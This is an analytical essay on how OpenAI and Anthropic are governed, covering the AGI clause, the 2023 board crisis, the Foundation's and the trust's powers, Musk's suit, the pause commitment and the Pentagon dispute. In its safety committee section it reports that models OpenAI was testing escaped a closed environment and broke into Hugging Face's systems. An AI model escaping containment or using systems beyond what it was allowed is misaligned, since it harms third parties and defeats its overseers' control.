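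Other industries have learned to avoid such vague triggers. Catastrophe bonds pay an insurer after a disaster, using money from the investors who bought them. Reuters describes a five-year legal fight between a reinsurer and bondholders over what a bond covered after a 2008 hurricane. Newer bonds tend to depend on something anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. Similarly, the buyer of a biotechnology company often promises to pay more if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. Nobody has found an equivalent for AGI. The $100 billion profit test came closest, but it measured something that mattered to investors.

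The clause still had value despite its vagueness. Microsoft could not be sure how a court would rule, and the person close to the company spoke of the "fear of them triggering the AGI clause". Microsoft gave up exclusive rights partly to remove that fear, which it would hardly have done if nobody could use the clause. A vague clause can frighten the other side more than a precise one because nobody can show that its conditions are still far from being met.

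The public needed OpenAI to declare AGI if the technology became too powerful for any company to own, even if doing so was expensive. Microsoft feared that OpenAI would declare it to save money. OpenAI's directors would have had to distinguish between these reasons while their company depended on Microsoft for most of its computing. They might have done so in 2019, when the nonprofit controlled the company and would have received all profits above the caps. Denying AGI to Microsoft would then have left the technology with an organisation whose legal duty was to humanity.

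By the end of October 2025 the profit caps were gone and the nonprofit was a minority shareholder. If the board had cut Microsoft off then, most of the money saved would have gone to SoftBank, OpenAI's staff and other investors, including Microsoft itself, which held 27 per cent. The clause could serve its original purpose only alongside the caps and the nonprofit's control. Without the caps, it would mostly have moved profit from one group of shareholders to another.

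The clause was also useful regardless of who got the money, because it required a formal decision, with consequences, on whether AGI had arrived. An outside panel would have looked at the evidence. Field points out that OpenAI may now never have to announce AGI. After the Amazon deal, Altman told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore no longer signing agreements that end when it arrives.

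## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its tests

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and was supposed to decide when it had reached AGI. The board also had the much broader power to dismiss the chief executive whenever it thought the mission required this, and did so in November 2023. Within five days he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had left the board.

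A right to appoint and remove directors doesn't need a defined trigger. Unlike the founders in the robotics example, the holder doesn't have to prove a breach to a judge and can replace the directors after losing confidence in them. The right also covers whatever the contracts leave open. But the holder has to find replacements whom the staff are willing to work for. Someone also has to choose the holder. A nonprofit has no shareholders to do this, and its directors usually pick their own successors.

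### What the nonprofit could do before 2025

From 2019 the nonprofit managed the for-profit partnership directly. According to Not For Private Gain, the partnership's operating agreement put the charitable mission above everything else, so the board could lawfully turn down profitable work. A simple majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive. Delaware's attorney general could sue the directors if they neglected the mission, because state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

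OpenAI's nonprofit board had limited knowledge of what the company was doing. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley found this "extremely concerning". Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the release as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

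### Five days in November 2023

The board then had six members: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. GeekWire reconstructed the following days from the trial exhibits.

On the night of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her to take over. She had less than a day to prepare.

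On Friday, Murati phoned Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon that he was fired. OpenAI immediately published a blog post saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. So did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several others. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign.

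By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to take in OpenAI's team and match their pay and unvested shares.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

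On Tuesday, Altman discussed possible directors with Microsoft's executives by text message. Nadella rejected one name, and Scott wrote "Strong strong no" about a candidate whose name is withheld in the court papers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, worried that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "so mercurial" and would have power over Altman's future. Altman said he would accept Summers and asked whether the others could too. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor.

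GeekWire describes Microsoft's role as close to a "shadow veto". That seems roughly right, though Summers got his seat despite Smith's doubts. Microsoft had no contractual right to comment on the candidates.

### Why the dismissal did not last

Altman got his job back without a court's help. The board was in a weak position because it needed him to run the company, like the buyer in Hart's example of a coal mine that only the present manager can run. Its weakness had little to do with its legal rights.

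Employees who threaten to resign together usually have to find new jobs one by one, and they lose their unvested shares. Microsoft's offer removed both obstacles. Spread over 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each. Staff also stood to lose their stakes in OpenAI if it collapsed, so they had financial reasons, as well as loyalty, for wanting Altman back.

If the directors had held out, the nonprofit would have kept the company's name, code and models. But Microsoft already had a licence to those models and supplied most of OpenAI's computing. If it had also hired the staff, it could have continued much of OpenAI's work without oversight from a nonprofit board. Even a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred taking Altman back to overseeing a company that had lost its staff.

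The $25 billion was nearly twice what Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI, and Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing". His worst case was that they would go to a competitor. He didn't have to spend the money, because the offer was enough to make the threatened resignations credible.

If one of Microsoft's investment agreements had barred it from hiring OpenAI's staff, they would have lost their easiest way to leave. No published account mentions such a clause. Google and others would still have hired many of the researchers, but probably not all of them together within a few days.

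### Whether the board was to blame

Some people blame the outcome on the directors' poor handling of the dismissal and think it shows little about nonprofit control. The directors gave staff one sentence of explanation, had no successor who would stand by the decision, and left their largest funder almost no time to react. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but had moved too fast, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The new directors had just reinstated Altman, so they had some interest in that conclusion, though the criticism of the timetable is hard to dispute.

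This probably explains why nearly everybody turned against the board so quickly. With evidence and a few weeks of preparation, the board might have kept the support of Murati, Sutskever and perhaps half the staff.

Better handling would not have removed the financial pressure, though. The nonprofit had control so that it could put the mission ahead of profit, for example by holding back a lucrative model. That would also have cost employees money, and Microsoft could again have offered them jobs. The 2023 dispute was about Altman's candour, so it is weak evidence of how staff would react if the board tried to stop something dangerous. Many might support the board, but directors who had watched their predecessors leave would have reason to hesitate.

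Altman's dismissal and return also put the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI in question. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's effort to restructure back to those events.

### The Foundation's rights since October 2025

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept part of its control after the recapitalisation. The company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, with its own board.

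| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board | The company's board |
| Who appoints that board | The nonprofit's own directors | The Foundation alone |
| Who can remove its members | The nonprofit's own directors | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders (up to a third of the board in 12 months) |
| Votes needed to dismiss the chief executive | A simple majority of the nonprofit's board | Two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors |
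| When the mission outranks profit | Always | On safety and security |
| Rights over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None beyond the powers above |

The Foundation's power to appoint comes from special Class N shares and doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. The Foundation also holds the ordinary shares it received in the recapitalisation, which then made up 26 per cent of the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it will receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make the company worth at least $5 trillion, based on its 2025 valuation. *Not for Private Gain* raises the concern that this bonus gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

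The shareholders' power to remove directors looks hard to use for now. If the Foundation voted its 26 per cent against a removal, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares, including Microsoft's, would have to vote in favour.

An analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, describes the rule that dismissing the chief executive takes a two-thirds vote of the non-employee directors. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) summarises the analysis. The company's board began with six non-employee directors, so three could block Altman's dismissal, or two if the bylaws require more than two-thirds. The rule would not have prevented his dismissal in 2023, when all three non-employee directors voted against him. The Foundation can also get round the rule by replacing the company's directors with people who would dismiss him.

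The OpenAI Foundation has the right to remove the company's directors, but its own directors would mostly be removing themselves. When the new structure began, every Foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The overlap supports his view, though the board of 2023 did try to impose its judgement.

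### What each attorney general can enforce

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed contract. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet the California office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give the office 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete. The office can hire experts to study the proposal and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation.

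The attorney general's right to notice is weaker than a right of consent, because he would have to persuade a judge to stop a sale he opposed. The memorandum also sets no penalty for a breach, so he would probably have to ask a court to order compliance. The nonprofit Foundation made the promises, so if the company broke one, his contract claim would be against the Foundation, which would then have to use its own powers over the company. This is a safer arrangement than the one in the robotics example, where the wrong subsidiary signed, because the Foundation controls the company.

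Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection after securing similar commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them, including advance notice of significant governance changes. Her main power, which predates these commitments, is to sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries if its directors breach their duties. She could argue, for example, that they failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission. She has less power than before over ordinary business decisions, because the nonprofit no longer makes them.

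Both offices obtained a rule, now in the company's certificate of incorporation, that its directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The promise to follow the 2018 OpenAI Charter is weaker. In that document, OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. California's memorandum requires the company to publish the document, and Delaware's terms have it use the principles. Not for Private Gain notes that the commitment would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

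Voters elect both attorneys general, so a successor could enforce these commitments more or less strictly, or agree to release OpenAI from some of them.

### The safety committee in practice

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions. But the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is not public.

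Kolter testified during the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He reported no pushback. These requests don't show that the committee would stop a release worth billions of dollars, but it has gone further than DeepMind's ethics board, which never made a decision.

The more serious test came before any release, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this in July 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a review of OpenAI's first months under the new terms, points out that on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but decided they didn't need to stop it. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed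 testing three days later. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

The committee consists of part-time directors, and the review found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them supervise the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September it had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

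### Musk's lawsuit

Attorneys general usually enforce the terms of charitable gifts in the United States, and donors can sue only in limited circumstances. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued anyway, claiming that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that he wanted more than $130 billion paid back to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring undone.

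Musk first had to show that his gifts had created a trust. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial, she called that question "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. OpenAI argued that his donations came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit, and that he had pushed for a for-profit arm and tried to control it. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, one of them, John Coates of Harvard, estimated that it had created around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit.

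On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously, after about 90 minutes, that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Because the jurors found the claims late, they also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

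The cut-off dates were August 2021 for the trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk's September 2020 tweet that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft" probably did not help his case, since it predates all three. Because OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps, starting in 2019, a donor who sued at the first step would have had little harm to show, but waiting until the harm was obvious risked missing the deadline.

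Musk said he would appeal. He could not do so automatically because other claims were unresolved, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the part he had lost. As of August she had not done so, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and in July the judge had appointed a retired federal judge to mediate, NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported.

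The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties. California's memorandum expressly reserves all of the attorney general's rights.

### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, but said it had not decided on timing and that some things were easier to do as a private company (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In November, Brockman said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

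The Foundation could keep control of OpenAI after a stock market listing. Investors have bought shares in Google and Facebook for years even though the founders' special shares outvote theirs. But issuing new shares would make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the Foundation's holding fell to 15 per cent, opponents would need the votes of about 78 per cent of the other shares to remove a director, instead of 90 per cent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing.

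New investors might also press the Foundation to give up its special shares in exchange for a higher valuation. California's memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. As of September 2026, all but one of that board's members also sat on the board of the company that would sell the stock.

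## Anthropic's trust and founder shares

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (WBUR, *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq*, 2026), while OpenAI is still preparing its own listing. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

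The new shareholders have little say over the company. Seven co-founders control just over half of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the directors.

### Why Anthropic has a trust

Anthropic's seven founders all used to work at OpenAI, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote most of OpenAI's charter. They set up Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that corporate law pushes directors to put shareholders' money first, and that this goes wrong when a company's decisions impose costs on people who never agreed to them. The public's $20 billion loss in the robotics example is such a cost.

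The remedy was to let a group of outsiders choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside counsel, describes these trustees as experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial interest in Anthropic, who choose their own successors.

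A few months after the trust began, OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman, and Anthropic's investors and customers wanted to know whether the same thing could happen at the company. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported a spokesperson's statement that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. That is true, but the trust chooses directors, who can dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat was possible.

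### Five classes of share

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before the listing, sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and most investors | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon; a public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
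| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

Class N is unusual because its holders are so large. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), yet neither can vote on ordinary matters. Microsoft had $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and could block an OpenAI merger. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the voting restriction generally ends with the sale.

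Google and Amazon still have influence as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend about $110 billion with each of them on cloud computing, regardless of how much it uses. But it also buys from Microsoft and others, so it depends on any one supplier less than OpenAI depended on Azure.

The founders' share is the newest part of the design. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported in August that Anthropic was preparing it to protect the founders from outside shareholders. The founders' economic stakes are fairly small. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings from the prospectus that total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, or around 13 per cent of the shares outstanding, worth $141 billion at the offer price. The Class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent no matter how many new shares Anthropic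 issues or how many the founders sell or give away.

Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share, so any four of the seven can decide. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the Class A vote, which gives public shareholders the deciding say. For example, if three founders favoured a proposal, three opposed it and one abstained, and 60 per cent of the Class A votes were in favour, the founders' share would also split 60 to 40 and the proposal would pass.

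Aghion and Bolton's model suggests that an investor who fears for his money may refuse to fund a founder who keeps control. Anthropic's investors still paid $81.3 billion for shares that cannot outvote the founders, even though Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" of the business, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The most likely explanation is that investors don't expect the conflict to cost them much. They might be right, in which case the structure would be unlikely to make Anthropic give up much profit.

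### How the seven seats are filled

The board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors through its Class T share, and shareholders elect the other three. Since Founder LLC has 50.1 per cent of the votes in those elections, the founders in effect choose all three.

The trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to choose the seventh director, who would fill its fourth seat. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a long review of the filing on his blog thezvi, describes this seat as "trickier" than the others. Without it, the trust has three of the seven directors, the same number as the founders.

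Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, says Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the nominating committee. The trust's majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that must approve the director who completes that majority.

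She is one member, and the rest of the committee may well outvote her, but the arrangement still makes it hard for the trust to give the last seat to someone management strongly opposes. This hardly matters in a quiet period, since a sensible trust would consult management anyway. However, the consent requirement could delay the trust if it wanted to replace a director quickly during a serious dispute over safety.

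Even with four directors, the trust couldn't tell them how to vote. It could only remove a director who disagreed and appoint someone else. Some board decisions also need a supermajority, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). If dismissing the chief executive is one of them and the threshold is two-thirds, it would take five votes out of seven, so at least one of the founders' directors would have to agree.

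### Who can overrule the trust

Outsiders have argued about this since 2023, mostly without access to the documents. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined an earlier version of the charter and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On that reading, the Class T share would last until the trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not take away its powers before then. The writer said this reading "seems crazy". That charter also gave the trust five days' notice before a transfer of at least half of the votes.

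Before the listing, people who studied the structure thought investors had the final say. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Gioino in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. He approved of this power because trustees who can be removed "can't go too far", and for the same reason he considered Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's.

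The October filing seems to have moved that power. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, using the employees' Class E shares, which exist for special votes of this sort. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many of her shares she has pledged to charity.

If he is right, Fried's argument needs some revision. The people who can restrain the trustees are now the managers whom the trustees are supposed to check, and those managers' staff. Neither group is interested only in profit, as an ordinary investor is. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, and the voting staff have made pledges of their own. But both groups still have an interest in a high share price, since the charities get more money when it rises. Each founder's remaining 20 per cent is also worth about $4 billion at the offer price.

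At OpenAI in November 2023, staff overruled the board by threatening to leave with Altman. Anthropic's founders and staff have a formal vote that could produce the same result without anyone resigning. This is a fair way to avoid the kind of collapse OpenAI risked, but it also means the trust can win a dispute only if much of the company agrees with it or the founders decide that a public fight with their own safety trust would look worse than giving in.

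### When the founders leave

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' Class F share without paying for it. Libnanews' *Anthropic* gives these terms from the final prospectus. The process begins only if at least five of the seven founders have left or lost their eligibility. The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time as the founders' share.

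Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust would keep its seats, and the people who could once overrule it would have lost their special votes. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. He doubts this would help much with safety, because the trust looks to him like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on aligning AI systems with human intentions.

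At the same stage the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would be up for election each year. Companies used to adopt this arrangement to slow down hostile takeovers. It would matter most if the trust had also lost its share, since a buyer would then need two annual elections to win a majority. According to The Standard, if someone who does not share the company's mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. As in any public benefit corporation, though, only shareholders could sue to enforce them.

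### The dropped promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", in which it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. As with Google's 2018 principles, the company had written the policy and could rewrite it, and nobody outside had a right to enforce it.

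The trust had a small part in this. The policy allowed the board to amend it after consulting the trustees, who had no veto. The trustees had also not yet secured a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust's progress, notes that Anthropic announced the majority only on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug maker Novartis. That was ahead of the promised date of September 2027 but seven weeks after the vote on the policy. No trustee is known to have objected publicly. The board already included directors chosen by the trust at the time of the vote, so an earlier majority might not have changed the outcome.

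Anthropic's defence is that a company that stops alone only hands the lead to less careful rivals. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company offers to embed outside evaluators with its staff but treats the rest of the slowdown as something the industry must do together.

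This argument is serious and may be correct, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals and made the promise anyway. The main change was in how much Anthropic would lose by pausing. Like the firm in *The Windfall Clause*, Anthropic had made its promise when the event that would trigger it seemed remote.

On the day of the listing, Amodei appeared to return to a firmer position. The company will take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", he wrote in a message on the company's website, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Read literally, this is a promise to slow down regardless of what competitors do, which is hard to reconcile with the February decision. The company can also replace the statement. A shareholder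 might conceivably sue over it as misleading, but she would have to show that she had lost money, and the company's failure to slow down would probably have increased her returns.

The listing makes a pause more expensive in some ways and less expensive in others. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. A long delay that drove customers away would leave it with bills over the next year about as large as its current annual revenue.

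Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a related private sale of shares brought in roughly another $105 billion. With about $237 billion, it could pay bills of $69.8 billion a year for more than three years without any revenue. That estimate is too generous because the company has other costs and most of the commitments fall in later years. Anthropic could still afford a pause of several months, but the pause of a year or two that Amodei asks of the industry would be much harder.

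*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog essay, lists five things that might make Anthropic hold back its next training run: its own scaling policy, its customers, the partners who finance its computing, its public shareholders and the trust. The essay treats the first four as constraints that no longer work or never did. On paper, the trust could impose a pause by electing four directors who want one. It is unknown whether it would, because nobody has seen the trustees oppose management.

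### The Pentagon's terms

In the month it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic kept other limits at considerable risk. Its terms with the US Department of Defense ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted these exclusions removed, and Anthropic refused.

President Donald Trump then said he was directing the government to stop working with Anthropic, and the Pentagon said it would declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to the timeline in CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Anthropic sued in March. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), citing the court's order, reports that on 27 August a federal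 court in northern California ruled that the Pentagon's designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case. It is less clear whether the ruling ended the sanctions under both laws, or how many agencies have resumed using Claude.

The lost contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The label threatened a much larger loss because defence contractors might also have had to stop using Claude, and in February nobody at Anthropic could have known how that would turn out. But investors' valuation of the company rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, while the lawsuit was still going on. Sales to businesses were growing so fast that the government's hostility had little visible effect.

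Anthropic's ban was easier to enforce than DeepMind's because Anthropic itself held the right and could enforce the ban by refusing to remove it. It did not have to discover a breach or persuade a court to act, while DeepMind's founders would have had to act against their own employer. The ban also covered a few identifiable uses that cost the company little revenue to give up, whereas a pause would have meant holding back its main product.

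Anthropic kept the term, but the Pentagon still got AI on conditions it liked when Google signed in April with much weaker wording. *the trust*, a blog post on these events, rightly notes that Anthropic had never refused military work in general. It had held to two specific exclusions, and the Pentagon tested exactly those.

The refusal can't obviously be credited to the trust, because it came from management two months before the trustees had chosen a majority of the board. Anthropic's actions in February 2026 don't show how a board chosen mostly by the trustees would behave when the founders want one thing and the mission seems to require another.

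### The critics and the ice cream precedent

Anthropic went public while facing a lawsuit from a coalition of advocacy organisations. The coalition alleges, Moran reports, that Anthropic and other AI developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic itself warns in its prospectus that AI could lead to new bioweapons and could evolve beyond what humans can understand and control, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

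The company is nevertheless pressing ahead. Mowshowitz thinks its central business plan is "closing the loop", meaning using its own models to build better ones, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei said at the listing that the goal is to make the industry better, whether or not Anthropic is winning at a given time. That is hard to reconcile with a plan that depends on keeping up with rivals, and the February decision is a good reason to doubt that the company will hold back when doing so is expensive.

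Fried and Reiter (2026) criticize Anthropic from the opposite direction in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, objecting to letting "self-appointed" guardians decide how much of other people's money to sacrifice. Their warning example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule the parent to protect the brand's social mission.

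For two decades the disputes stayed private. In 2021 the independent directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Investors and several American states protested. The states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion of market value over the following months. Part of that fall came from investors' dislike of Unilever's failed bid, in January 2022, for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. It later spun off its ice cream business.

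Fried concludes that guardians with too much power can damage both the investors and their own cause. The facts can also suggest that the directors had too little power. They used their written right once on something that mattered to Unilever, and Unilever bypassed them within a year. On this reading, the problem was that Unilever still owned the business and could sign contracts in its name.

Anthropic's trust is better placed on this point because it elects the directors of the company that owns the models, and there is no parent company to bypass it. But the trustees would face a similar choice to Ben & Jerry's directors, because they might lose their power after using it against the founders once.

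### Companies that foundations own

Fried told Gioino that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever installed guardians who can override investors. This list leaves out many companies in northern Europe whose guardians are also their owners. In Denmark, founders have often left their shares to a foundation with a charitable purpose and a board that picks its own successors. The drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg both have such owners.

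*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundations kept their companies longer, and those companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. This is the best evidence available that a self-perpetuating board with a mission can control a large business for generations without ruining it.

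It is weaker evidence that the foundations caused the companies to survive. A founder usually gives a company to a foundation late in life, after it has done well. Suppose 40 out of every 100 new companies last 20 years and 10 last 40 years. A 20-year-old company then has a one in four chance of reaching 40, against one in ten for a new one, even if ownership makes no difference. Comparing companies of the same age, size and industry removes part of this difference, but it can't account for the founder's private knowledge of how solid the business was when he gave it away.

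The foundations differ more basically from Anthropic's trust because they own shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28 per cent of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77 per cent of its votes, and it funds its scientific grants largely from the company's dividends. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs, the foundation pressed for faster change, and the chairman and several other directors left the board. An owner with that much money at stake watches the business closely and has the knowledge and motive to step in. But the motive in that case was commercial, and a long record of keeping companies alive provides little evidence about whether a foundation would hold back a profitable product because it was dangerous.

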